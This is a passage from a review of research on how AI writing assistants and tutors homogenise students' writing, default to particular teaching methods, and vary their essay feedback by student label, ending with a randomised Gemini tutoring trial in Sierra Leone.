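| GPT-4o | 1.92 | 0.63 | 7.88 | 7.21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.72 | 0.83 | 8.68 | 8.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.55 | 0.17 | 3.98 | 4.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 3.77 | 0.72 | 6.50 | 7.36 |

All four models, two of them Chinese, removed most of the words that address or include the reader. They treated certainty differently, and DeepSeek even added hedges. One student opened by asking whether restaurants should ban smoking and said they hated people who smoked there. As in the American essays, GPT-4o replaced this personal reason with an impersonal one, a health risk that is "universally acknowledged".

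The models' changes were partly a result of the prompt, which specified "elite American/British academic discourse". Liu and Zhu defend this wording by saying that students often ask to sound like native speakers, but a request to fix errors might have preserved much more of the original writing. They also treat the narrower spread of scores after revision as evidence that the models erased regional differences. But a feature that has almost disappeared will usually vary less in absolute terms. Relative to the average, the spread in the use of "we", "you" and "our" grew for three of the four models. Without essays by American students for comparison, nobody can tell whether the lost features were Chinese or just typical of students.

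### Changed drafts and changed writers

These experiments all measured text that people wrote with an assistant or that a model revised, so they show changes in drafts. None of them compared what people wrote unaided before and after a period of using AI, which would be needed to show a lasting change in their own writing. The closest experimental evidence is about opinions. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-sided writing assistants changed the views people held after they finished writing.

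Some writers describe a change in their habits. For *Writing back with AI*, Alhabbash, Al Mohammedi and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine Arab students in the United Arab Emirates who write academic English with AI tools. Most valued and trusted the help at first. One felt relieved to have "a teacher who never made mistakes", and another used AI to sound more formal because he feared his supervisor would judge his grammar. The study did not check whether supervisors responded better to the polished work.

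Later, the students noticed what the tools removed. One said that AI flattened his metaphors. Another complained that it made his sentences shorter and colder, whereas "in Arabic we build ideas slowly". Several eventually used it selectively, for example by writing the first draft alone or undoing any correction that changed their tone. By their own account, the lasting effect was to make them more careful about accepting suggestions. But the researchers chose people who had already reported this kind of experience, so students who still accept every correction would not have been in the sample. The researchers also relied on the students' memories instead of comparing their texts over time.

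Changes across a whole population are easier to measure but harder to attribute to AI. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to guess authors' native languages from the English abstracts of research papers, using eight groups that counted American and British English separately. The better model was right 72.8% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the fall came before 2023, and the later fall was not statistically significant. Machine translation improved greatly in 2016, so it may have weakened traces of native languages before chatbots were common. The authors also differed between periods, and the researchers inferred their native languages from names and workplaces.

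When Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the abstracts, accuracy fell more than it had over the whole period. Heavier use of AI could therefore remove more of these traces, even if each author's unaided writing stays the same. French, German and Italian authors had used "a" and "the" more often than East Asian authors, but in the latest papers their use fell towards the East Asian level, so the published abstracts were not simply becoming more American.

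## The teaching methods that models produce by default

Teachers ask models to plan lessons, write exercises and comment on essays, and students ask them for help. Each time, the model has to follow some teaching method, even if the request doesn't specify one. People may not notice the method if it resembles how they were taught at school.

### National scripts for a lesson

Stigler and Hiebert, in *Teaching Is a Cultural Activity*, call people's shared picture of a lesson a cultural script, and argue that teachers learn it mainly by growing up with it. They compare a lesson to a family dinner. Nobody studies how to hold a family dinner, but everyone would be surprised to get a bill at the end. Similarly, most adults could walk into a classroom and act like a teacher, because they spent years watching teachers.

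Their evidence comes from the Third International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which compared students in 41 countries. For its 1995 video study, researchers filmed one eighth-grade maths lesson in each of 231 classrooms in Germany, Japan and the United States. According to Stigler and Hiebert (1997), a typical American teacher showed how to solve a sample problem, then had students practise on similar ones. A typical Japanese teacher set one or two problems that students did not yet know how to solve, let them try, compared their solutions and summed up the main point.

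When the researchers asked what students should mainly learn from the lesson, 61% of the American teachers named a skill, while 73% of the Japanese teachers named a new way of thinking. Four college maths teachers analysed 30 lessons from each country without knowing which country each lesson came from. They found deductive reasoning in 62% of the Japanese lessons, 21% of the German ones and none of the American ones.

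A second study shows why these scripts should not be treated as a contrast between East and West. *Highlights From the TIMSS 1999 Video Study* (National Center for Education Statistics, 2003) covers 638 lessons from seven countries. In Japan, 54% of the problems in an average lesson called for connecting mathematical ideas. In Hong Kong, 84% called for using a procedure, the highest share of any country with data. Students in both places had among the highest test scores, so the study found no single method behind good results. The recordings are good evidence that teaching methods vary between countries, but they are more than 25 years old, and the Japanese ones date from the first study, so they are a poor guide to how these countries teach now.

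### Three ways to teach one sum

In direct instruction, the teacher demonstrates a method, and students practise it first with help and then alone. To teach 1/2 + 1/4, for example, she explains that the bottom numbers must match before students can add the fractions. A half is two quarters, so the sum becomes 2/4 + 1/4, which is 3/4. She warns the class not to add the bottom numbers, then sets 1/2 + 1/8. A student writes 4/8 + 1/8 = 5/8, and the teacher confirms the answer and sets a harder sum.

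In guided inquiry, students try a problem before anyone shows them how to solve it, and the teacher builds the lesson on their attempts. For example, she asks how much of a paper strip they would have if they combined 1/2 of it with 1/4 of it. One student adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers and gets 2/6. Another folds the strip into quarters and counts three. The teacher writes both answers on the board and asks which is right. Someone points out that 2/6 is a third, which is less than the half they started with, and the teacher explains why the parts must be the same size. A Japanese teachers' manual that Stigler and Hiebert describe recommends a similar lesson, in which students make this mistake and examine its consequences.

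In Socratic questioning, a tutor leads a student to the answer through a series of questions, each responding to her last reply. For example, a student adding 1/2 and 1/4 writes 2/6. The tutor asks whether 2/6 is more or less than a half, and she says it is less. The tutor then asks whether adding a quarter to a half could give less than a half, and she crosses out her answer. When the tutor asks how many quarters make a half, she says two, and sees that the total is three quarters.

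All three methods reach 3/4, but they differ in who finds the error and who states the rule. Teachers also combine them. In the 1995 recordings, 71% of Japanese lessons included some lecturing, compared with about 15% of German and American ones, because Japanese teachers often explained an idea after students had struggled with it. It is therefore hard to identify a teacher's method from how often they explain things without also knowing when they do it.

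### Lesson plans from earlier models

Three studies found that earlier models' lesson plans leaned towards direct instruction. For *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2024 for an ordinary plan and a "highly interactive" plan on each of the 53 topics in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum. Gemini declined some topics, such as elections, which left 310 plans with 2,230 activities. Whatever the topic, the plans tended to have an introduction, about four activities and a conclusion.

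Trust and colleagues coded each activity using Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used ranking of thinking skills. Remembering facts accounted for 45% of the activities, applying information for 24% and understanding ideas for 21%. Only 10% reached the top three levels, which are analysing, evaluating and creating. Asking Gemini for a highly interactive lesson reduced the share of activities based on remembering from 61% to 43%, but did not increase the share based on creating. Gemini's extension activities were far more demanding than its classwork, with 55 of 65 reaching the top three levels, compared with 58 of the 615 activities for class time.

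The researchers also coded the activities using the education scholar James Banks's four-level scale of multicultural content. Lessons at the first level mention a few heroes or holidays. Those at the second add material about other groups without changing the main story, those at the third present events as excluded groups experienced them, and those at the fourth have students act on a social problem. About 94% of activities had no multicultural content, and nearly all the rest were at the second level. Only one reached the third level, and none reached the fourth. The plans on the Civil War and civil rights covered the constitutional amendments but not the work of Frederick Douglass or Ida B. Wells.

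The study has no plans written by teachers to compare with the models' plans, so it can't show that a teacher gives a worse lesson with a model's plan than with her own. The coding also gives a short icebreaker the same weight as a long debate. Most lessons need some introduction, so equal weighting raises the share for remembering.

In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues generated 90 lesson plans for maths, science and history, a third of them with GPT-4 and the rest with MagicSchool and SchoolAI, two commercial services for teachers. They scored how much the plans let students set goals and make choices, and sorted the classroom talk into five types: rote drilling, questions that test recall, instruction, discussion, and dialogue that builds a common understanding. Rote drilling was the most common, followed by instruction and discussion, and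 dialogue was largely absent. They give no percentages, and the typical plan they describe, in which the teacher defines a concept and works through examples, sounds more like instruction than drilling, so the order of the top two types is doubtful.

Chen and colleagues then built their own generator on GPT-4, with a definition of student agency in its prompt. Its plans scored much higher for agency, which is unsurprising because the prompt described what earned a high score. The result still shows that the model could plan a different kind of lesson from the one it produced by default.

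In *ChatGPT's Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel (2026) found that the default also changed when the prompt included one sentence about the school. They asked ChatGPT-4 for a unit of five eighth-grade probability lessons. One prompt didn't describe the school, another described a "successful" school with high exam scores, and a third described a "struggling" one with low scores. All three said the students were working at grade level. The researchers ran each prompt three times, which produced 45 lesson plans, and sorted the 368 verbs that described what the teacher should do.

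| Teacher's actions | No description | "Successful" | "Struggling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show or explain | 58% | 47% | 43% |
| Discuss or elicit ideas | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| Monitor, support or assess | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| Manage the classroom | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Attend to feelings | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Explaining was more common than eliciting ideas in every version. Two of the three units for the successful school included advanced topics, such as formal set notation, that appeared in no other unit. The units for the struggling school had more tests and more encouragement, including instructions to celebrate progress and build a supportive atmosphere. Rubel and Goidel compare this to older research on American schools, which found that working-class children learned to follow rules while richer children learned to think independently.

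That comparison fits the difference in topics better than the difference in teaching method. The ratio of explaining to eliciting was slightly lower for the struggling school (1.6) than with no description (1.7), so the label did not make the teaching more direct. The evidence is also limited, because the 368 verbs come from only nine responses. Rubel and Goidel acknowledge that the model may have reacted to the negative tone of "struggling" rather than to any idea about who attends such a school.

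### Comparing models with American teachers

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) includes the human comparison that the civics study lacked. The human baseline for maths was 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, an American curriculum. The baseline for feedback was 3,021 comments that 61 experienced American teachers had written on 448 student essays. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote problems from a description of each maths unit and commented on essays from the same collection. The researchers removed problems and comments that failed a basic quality check, because nonsense can look varied.

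They measured variety in three ways. The first, Self-BLEU, is the average overlap in wording between pairs of texts. For two texts of equal length, it is approximately

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^(1/3)

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of single words, two-word runs and three-word runs in one text that also occur in the other. "Find the area of the circle" shares 5 of 6 words, 4 of 5 two-word runs and 3 of 4 three-word runs with "Find the area of the square". The product is 0.5, and its cube root is about 0.79. The average for GPT-5.2's maths problems was higher than this, at 0.85, compared with 0.39 for the human ones.

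The second measure was similarity in meaning, calculated with the same cosine formula as in the autocomplete experiment with Indian and American writers. Tan and colleagues calculated both measures again after replacing details such as names and numbers with labels, so that a problem about Jada's sleeping bag would not count as new if only the name changed to Omar. Every model was more repetitive than people on every version of both measures. In maths, for example, overlap in wording was 73–136% higher than for people, and similarity in meaning was 41–112% higher.

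The third measure was what students were asked to do. Claude Sonnet 5 sorted the problems and comments by type, and its labels matched human ones in 88–96% of the samples the researchers checked. A comment could belong to several types.

| Type of work | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems that ask for a calculation | 49% | 81% |
| Comments that ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
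| Comments that ask for more detail | 18% | 28% |
| Comments that give a correction | 25% | 56% |
| Comments phrased as a command | 47% | 73% |

Mechanical fixes, such as correcting the spelling of "necessary", require no new reasoning. They were already common in the teachers' comments, and the models made them more common. Requests for students to connect two parts of an essay, or to judge whether its tone suited the reader, became rarer. In maths, about 96% of the models' problems involved calculating an answer or constructing something, such as a plot. Fewer than 1% involved analysing someone's reasoning, for example by explaining a mistake in a worked solution.

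The comparison is fairer for essay feedback than for maths problems. Curriculum writers plan a unit's problems as a set and spread them over different lessons, whereas each model wrote one problem at a time from the same description of the whole unit. Some of the extra repetition in maths therefore comes from the study's design. For the feedback, models and teachers had the same assignments and student essays, so the rise in mechanical fixes from 48% to 73% is the stronger result. However, 61 teachers will differ from one another more than one model does from itself, and one teacher's comments might also look repetitive.

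### More variety without other kinds of work

Tan and colleagues tried two prompts that ask for 20 responses at once. One told the model to estimate how likely each response was, and the other asked for responses that "represent diverse instructional values". For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the prompts reduced the overlap in wording by about a third and the similarity in meaning by 28%. With either prompt, Gemini's maths problems were about as varied in meaning as the human ones. In maths, though, 25% to 51% of the two models' reduction in wording overlap came from details such as new names and numbers.

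The kinds of work changed less. Calculation problems fell from 81% to 64% across the models, about halfway to the human share. That is more than a surface change, but the share of problems that asked students to analyse, connect or create hardly moved. In feedback, mechanical fixes fell by only 9%. The models reworded familiar tasks, which scores as variety on measures of wording and meaning.

The researchers also trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the human examples from half of the maths units and essay assignments, and tested them on the other half. Both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the models' writing more varied on average, but calculation and construction still made up 96% of the maths problems. The human and model essay comments used in DPO differed so much in style that the models could identify the preferred comment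 without learning anything about teaching.

Fine-tuning on the teachers' comments changed the models' feedback but did not improve it. The models asked questions in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% of the human examples, and relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" Only about 75% of their comments were accurate and relevant. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models had copied teachers' style but not their judgement. The training experiment did not include GPT-5.2 or Gemini, and a larger model might learn more from the same examples.

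The human baseline is entirely American, so the study shows that models offer a narrower range of work than these American materials do, but not that the models' teaching method is American. The 81% share of calculation problems is closer to the 84% share of procedural problems in the Hong Kong lessons than to anything in the Japanese ones, although the two studies used different categories. The three lesson-plan studies don't show whether the method is American either, because none of them compared plans for different countries. Rubel and Goidel call for such comparisons, and for tests of whether other countries' labels for schools change lessons in similar ways.

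### Tutors designed to ask questions

Students who take their homework to a general chatbot mostly get explanations and answers. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to 203 students on an artificial intelligence course at an American university. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. It gave a complete solution in 55.2% of replies and an explanation in 40.3%. It asked students to reason for themselves in 2.0% and gave a hint in 0.3%.

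The program that sorted the replies often mistook solutions for explanations, so the true share of solutions may be higher. The students were working on programming assignments and often asked for code, which makes a direct answer more likely. How much help a student received added almost nothing to predictions of exam scores, but nearly all of them received a lot, so the amount may still matter.

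Some developers train models to teach differently. Lee and colleagues describe two such models, LearnLM and SocraticLM. LearnLM's post-training includes examples of teaching, so that a developer or teacher can specify how it should behave. SocraticLM replaces the usual pattern of question and answer with Socratic tutoring. A LearnLM user can in principle ask for direct instruction, while SocraticLM's designers have already chosen questioning.

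A tutor that asks questions does not necessarily respond well to the answers. *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with *GuideEval*, which is based on conversations from a Socratic tutoring platform for middle-school science. The researchers wrote contrasting student replies, such as a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and GPT-4o-mini scored how models responded. The table compares SocraticLM with GLM-4-9B, the general model it is based on. Scores in the last row range from 0 to 3, and the others from 0 to 1.

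| Behaviour | GLM-4-9B | SocraticLM |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a right answer | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Makes clear that an answer is wrong | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Adapts the explanation after a wrong answer | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Adapts the explanation for a confused student | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Depth of questions after a right answer | 1.90 | 1.33 |

In the fractions example, such a tutor might respond to 2/6 with another question and never make clear that the answer was wrong. SocraticLM's questions were also shallower than those of the general model. These scores are for one small model, so they don't show that Socratic tutors in general fail. Larger general models also had trouble with wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 0.95 for confirming right answers but only 0.48 for making clear that an answer was wrong.

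### Whose idea of good teaching

The scores depend on what the rubric's designers value. In *GuideEval*, a reply that explains without asking anything gets 0 for questioning, while one that asks what would happen if the conditions changed gets 3. Another part of the rubric rewards better explanations for confused students, but once a student has understood, a tutor can get full marks for questioning only by asking for more reasoning. A teacher who prefers to move on to practice would score lower even if her students learned just as much.

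Liu and colleagues work at Beijing Normal University, but they base their rubric on Bloom's taxonomy and on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that teaching should aim just beyond what a student can do alone. The nationality of a rubric's designers is therefore a poor guide to the teaching tradition it favours. The lesson-plan studies also used scales that rank creating above remembering, or dialogue above instruction. Chen and colleagues state their preference openly and want developers to give their tools a "bias" towards modern educational ideals.

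Educators disagree about those ideals. Supporters of direct instruction cite evidence that it works well, particularly for struggling students. In *Why ChatGPT for Teachers Might Make Things Worse*, Hendrick objects to OpenAI's product for teachers because it puts activities before knowledge. This is almost the opposite of Chen and colleagues' complaint about lesson generators. Supporters of dialogue reply that direct instruction can become rote work for poor children while richer ones learn to argue. But confident students can dominate a discussion, and problems set in "real life" can confuse working-class students whose lives are different. Rubel and Goidel set out both cases and conclude that neither method is clearly fairer.

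Automatic judges can also favour feedback typical of models. When Tan and colleagues used three models to check the quality of essay comments, the judges often marked down types of comment that models rarely write. One teacher had written "I love that you stay in contact with the library", which doesn't correct the essay but may matter to the student.

A tutor that adapts to one student at a time also follows a particular idea of teaching, whether it explains or asks questions. Stigler and Hiebert report that American teachers tended to see differences between students as an obstacle and individual tutoring as the ideal. Japanese teachers saw these differences as a resource, because a class with many ideas has more solutions to compare. They thought tailoring lessons to individual students unfairly limited what those students could learn. In the guided inquiry lesson on fractions, the class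 found the mistake by comparing 2/6 with the answer of a student who had folded her strip into quarters, but a student working alone with a chatbot has no classmate's answer to compare with her own.

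## How AI teaching fits different classrooms and students

A teacher who plans lessons with a model can rewrite anything that doesn't suit her class before students see it. How much the model's default output matters therefore depends partly on how much rewriting it needs and whether she has the time and knowledge to do it.

### The work of making an output usable

Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, use the term "cultural distance" for the gap between what a model produces by default and what a particular classroom needs. They judge it by the teacher's effort. The distance is low if she only has to change a few words, and medium if she has to prompt repeatedly or add her own knowledge. It is high if nothing she tries gives a usable result, or if a rule blocks the request.

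The idea comes from interviews with 30 schoolteachers who often use AI, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. The table shows how many teachers in each place described each kind of experience.

| Task or obstacle | Distance | South Africa | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to parents and students | Low | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Engaging class activities | Low | 7 | 8 | 5 |
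| Test questions | Medium | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Activities based on local culture | Medium | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Languages and traditions missing from the training data | High | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Company or school rules | High | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A special education teacher in Taiwan had a low-distance problem. She had to tell a parent that an autistic child would be changing schools, and she couldn't think of what to say. ChatGPT suggested letting the child play at the new school a few times first and gradually pointing out what was good about it. She followed the advice, and the move went smoothly.

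A South African English teacher found AI vague about local culture, so she took its general suggestions for teaching Shakespeare and added a comparison with Zulu marriages, which she described as very hard to end. She was satisfied with the result, but a teacher can oversimplify a culture too, and the study did not collect the views of students or other Zulu speakers on the comparison.

Another South African teacher wanted ChatGPT to explain concepts in Sepedi, the language he teaches. It is an official language, and many of his students speak it at home. The answers were ungrammatical or made no sense, and some were in Sesotho, a related language. After several attempts, he went back to English. In Taiwan, a kindergarten teacher wanted material on two Indigenous dishes of raw meat marinated with millet, which differ in how long the meat is marinated. ChatGPT could not tell them apart. The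 researchers also searched for the dishes and found almost nothing, and the teacher said that people normally ask the village elders.

These failures need different remedies. Training on more web pages could improve a model's Sepedi, but it won't help with a recipe that nobody has written down. The Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot refused some questions about Taiwan because of its company's policy.

The definition of culture is broad enough to include the curriculum and the level of the class. An American teacher whose third-graders got algebra questions therefore counts as an example of medium distance, although most people would call that a problem of difficulty. A Texas school's ban on AI counts as high distance even though no model produced anything. The row on missing languages and traditions is the clearest evidence about culture in the ordinary sense. Seven of the ten South African teachers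 described such a failure, and none of the Americans did. The figures count teachers who mentioned a problem, not how often it occurs, and the sample included no teachers who had already given up on AI.

Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, found similar problems within the United States. They surveyed 15 educators in Hawaii and interviewed four, all from public schools with programmes taught mainly in Hawaiian. The state requires Hawaiian language, culture and history in every subject, and it was about to require computer science in every school. Fourteen of the 15 found it very or extremely challenging to find computer science materials in Hawaiian that suited the culture.

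One teacher complained that AI relied on phrases such as "the lush tropical paradise of Hawai'i". Another said ChatGPT presented colonisation positively. A third got better lessons by asking for them "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology", meaning a Hawaiian way of knowing, but thought it strange that she had to. She said the tool assumed she wanted the Hawaiian language with a Western perspective.

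General knowledge of Hawaii may still not be local enough. A teacher in rural Maui found that students responded best to stories about their own town, which he had learned from his wife, who grew up there. Even so, 12 of the 15 educators said they would use an AI tool made for Hawaiian-language schools, and the other three were unsure. One said that a Hawaiian-based unit had taken her and her colleagues about six weeks to build, and that the main benefit of AI was "getting time back". Four of the educators had never used AI and the rest used it only occasionally, so their answers reflect hopes more than experience.

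### The same essay with a different student

One way to save teachers this work is to tell the model who the students are. *Marked Pedagogies* tests how models use that information when commenting on essays. The study used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were about whether a school should require community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is natural. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models, all now old, commented on each essay in the role of a middle-school English teacher.

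Each model received every essay 13 times, once with no description of the writer and 12 times with a sentence such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is White". Since the essay stayed the same, any consistent difference in the comments came from that sentence.

To find the differences, the researchers compared how often each word appeared under two descriptions. Suppose that "English" appears 60 times in 10,000 words of comments for students labelled Hispanic, and 20 times in 10,000 words for the same essays labelled White. The log-odds ratio is

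ln[(60/9,940) / (20/9,980)] ≈ 1.10

A log ratio of 0 means the word is equally common in both sets of comments. Dividing the log ratio by its standard error, √(1/60 + 1/20) ≈ 0.26, gives a z-score of about 4.3. The researchers counted a word as distinctive if its z-score was above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If "English" had appeared three times in one set and once in the other, the ratio would have been almost the same, but the z-score would have been only about 1, too low to count. The full method also adjusts each count using the word's combined frequency in both sets, so that rare words don't produce extreme ratios.

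The table lists some of the 20 most distinctive words on each side, after the researchers removed words about the essay topics and words that stood out in only one model.

| Label | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | powerful, systemic, experience | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Hispanic | White | family, English, formal | evidence, reasoning, counterargument |
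| Asian | White | respect, education, academic | evidence, counterargument, unclear |
| English learner | No description | spelling, tense, plural | evidence, reasoning, counterargument |
| Learning disability | No description | simpler, shorter, great | reasoning, analysis, argument |

Some comments were plain stereotypes. GPT-4o suggested that a student labelled Hispanic add "family responsibilities" as a reason against community service. It told a student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Students labelled Black got more praise, such as "Your personal story is powerful!", while GPT-3.5 told a student labelled White to avoid the first person and present facts.

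According to the paper's discussion, models responded as if Black, Hispanic and Asian students, as well as English learners, had limited English. The paper's word list mostly contradicts this for Black students, because "grammar", "spelling" and "correct" were less common in feedback to students labelled Black than to those labelled White. The risk for Black students was too little criticism of any kind. Earlier research found that human teachers also criticized too little, especially White teachers commenting on minority students' work.

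The 20 words typical of the English learner label made up 4.9% of the comments with no student description and 8.7% of those with the label. The share for words typical of the Black label rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was certain because the researchers had chosen words that were more common under each label. Describing a student as White also raised the share of the words typical of the Black label by about a third, so any mention of race seems to prompt some talk about identity. The distinctive words for the racial labels also depended heavily on the assignment, with only 24–38% appearing on the lists for both essay topics.

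Different comments are not always worse. An English learner may well want help with verb tenses, and a teacher who knew of a learning disability would probably change her comments too. The harm in those cases is that those students got help with argument less often. A racial label gives no information about what an essay needs, but the prompt encouraged the models to use it by asking for comments that would "best address the student's needs" and giving only one fact about the student. A tool that also had the student's earlier essays might rely less on the label. The study did not test whether the comments helped anyone write better.

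Names alone had a much weaker effect than descriptions. When the researchers used names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead, Black names led to somewhat more of the words typical of feedback to students labeled Black. Some other names caused small shifts, but the results were inconsistent and often noisy. A teacher who leaves a name on an essay therefore risks much less than one who adds a description, but she may not control what the model receives. FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds* notes that learning platforms already hold records of students' language status and past achievement, which built-in AI could use. Mei Tan, the study's lead author, recommends that teachers check the comments before students see them, although this means students no longer get instant feedback.

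Withholding all information about a student also has a drawback. The 20 words typical of comments for low achievers, such as "should", "spelling" and "unclear", made up 10.6% of the comments when the models were told nothing about the student. The share was 13.0% for students described as below the class standard and 6.4% for those described as above it. By this measure, the models' default feedback is closer to what they give weak writers than to what they give strong ones.

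A teacher can give the model useful information with less risk of stereotyping by telling it what the class has studied or where the examiners expect a thesis, instead of labelling the student.

### Tools that adapt lessons

Some tools for teachers begin with the students' backgrounds. *LLMs to Support K-12 Teachers in Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CulturAIEd, which uses GPT-4o mini to adapt lessons about AI. After a teacher enters the demographics of her class, the tool suggests basic and more thorough changes, scores the lesson against a rubric and answers questions. To steer teachers away from token changes, it shows how these differ from meaningful ones.

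Four teachers tried it in sessions of up to two hours. Beforehand, they rated their confidence in spotting chances to make a lesson culturally responsive at 3 to 5 out of 5, and afterwards all four rated it 5. Some of the gain may have come from an ordinary checklist they also used to adapt lessons during the session. Confidence is also a weak measure here, because a teacher could feel more confident after accepting a cliché. Wang and colleagues warn that the model could produce clichés and that teachers need training to catch them.

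An AI tool can avoid offensive stereotypes and still produce a generic lesson. In *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (2025), experts rated AI-written lesson plans in science, technology, the arts and mathematics for countries in the Global South. They found few overt stereotypes and liked the use of community objects and local comparisons. But the plans tended to follow standard templates, treated historical injustices superficially and sometimes mistranslated local languages.

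Other developers give the model local material to work from. In *AdaPT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first had six Chinese teachers try a tool that helped them write lesson plans from scratch. The teachers found that it didn't suit them, since they normally revise existing plans. AdaPT therefore takes a good plan from one school and adapts it for another, for instance by replacing city examples with rural ones, and explains each change. Nine teachers who tried it said it reduced their workload, and three specialists judged the results suitable for the target school. The tool also adjusts task difficulty to a profile of the class. This is useful if the profile is accurate, but it could make it easier to give weaker classes only basic work.

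The largest of these studies, *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025), followed 1,043 government school teachers in the Indian state of Karnataka. They used a tool built around the state's textbooks. A model drafted lesson plans, 23 curators checked them, and teachers adapted them to their classes. The plans followed a five-step method in which students explore a topic before the teacher formally explains it. The state's education department required this method, so it did not come from the model's default.

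Teachers spent less time planning and felt less stress, partly because the plans also met their schools' paperwork requirements. They moved somewhat towards activity-based lessons, although staff shortages and administrative duties limited the change. The English plans were reliable, but the Kannada ones needed extensive editing even though the team had tuned a translation model for the purpose. Curators and teachers whose schools used Kannada, the state's main language, therefore had the most to correct.

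All four studies measured what teachers or experts thought of the plans, or how long planning took. Researchers have to test students to find out whether AI teaching helps them in a place far from where the tool was made.

### A mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode designed to ask questions instead of giving answers. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools in one district of Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. The other classes continued as usual.

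The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students used the tutor on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned before the teacher summed up. Teachers also wrote the opening prompts, and they learned in training how to mention the grade and the country. Guiding questions appeared in 76.4% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2.1%. This was almost the reverse of what the American university students got from a general chatbot.

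After adjusting for starting scores, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others at the end. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. An outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

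Google and Fab AI equate the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The equivalent is this large partly because students in those countries tend to progress slowly. In the classrooms without Gemini, average scores rose by only 0.007 standard deviations during the trial.

That slow progress is one reason a tool built abroad could help. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and a tutor doesn't have to suit a class perfectly to improve on what students would otherwise get. Mathematics also depends less on local culture than most subjects do, because fractions work the same way in Port Loko as in California. Teachers did much of the work of adapting the lessons to their classes by choosing the topics, writing the prompts and helping pairs who were stuck. Working in pairs and discussing as a class also let students compare their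 answers with other people's.

The cultural mismatches teachers described were mostly easy to fix. One teacher said his students didn't understand when Gemini responded to a right answer with "Exactly!", since their teachers say "Correct" and ask the class to clap, until he explained in one sentence that Gemini was congratulating them. In Xiao and colleagues' terms, this mismatch is a low distance. Another teacher reported that Gemini offered to teach the laws of indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, and then did.

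Reading was a more serious obstacle. Eleven teachers in the follow-up discussions said that weak reading or writing made it hard for students to use Gemini, and some said its answers were too long. But students' gains did not clearly differ by English reading score. Nine teachers had paired stronger students with weaker ones, which may have helped the weaker readers.

Students who were already better at mathematics gained more. The estimated benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a student's starting score, so a student one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one equally far below would gain about 0.06. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges this gap on Google DeepMind's behalf and says that tools should bring the largest gains to the students who need them most.

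The appendix to the trial report also shows a difference between grades that the main text doesn't mention. Eighth-graders gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while seventh-graders did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.078). Only 16 of the classrooms were in seventh grade, too few for much confidence in that figure, but the average of 0.258 may not describe either grade well.

An average gain doesn't show which students the method suits. The results by gender showed no clear difference, and the report gives no results by home language or ethnic group. The study also can't separate the effect of Gemini's questions from the effects of the other changes, because the comparison classes had neither the devices nor the new lesson structure. Their teachers had received the same training but taught as usual.

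Google plans trials in more countries. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) is a registered trial on science scores in Indian junior schools. Repeating the result there would show that the approach can help in more than one school system. To learn whether guided questions suit these students better than explanations, researchers would have to give some classes a tutor that explains, while keeping the devices, pairs and discussion the same.

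## Documents that describe whose language and judgements went into a model

A school choosing an AI tutor can rarely run a trial like the one in Sierra Leone. It could instead read a description of the data used to build the tutor, if the developer has written one. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard formats for these descriptions.

### The main formats and their fields

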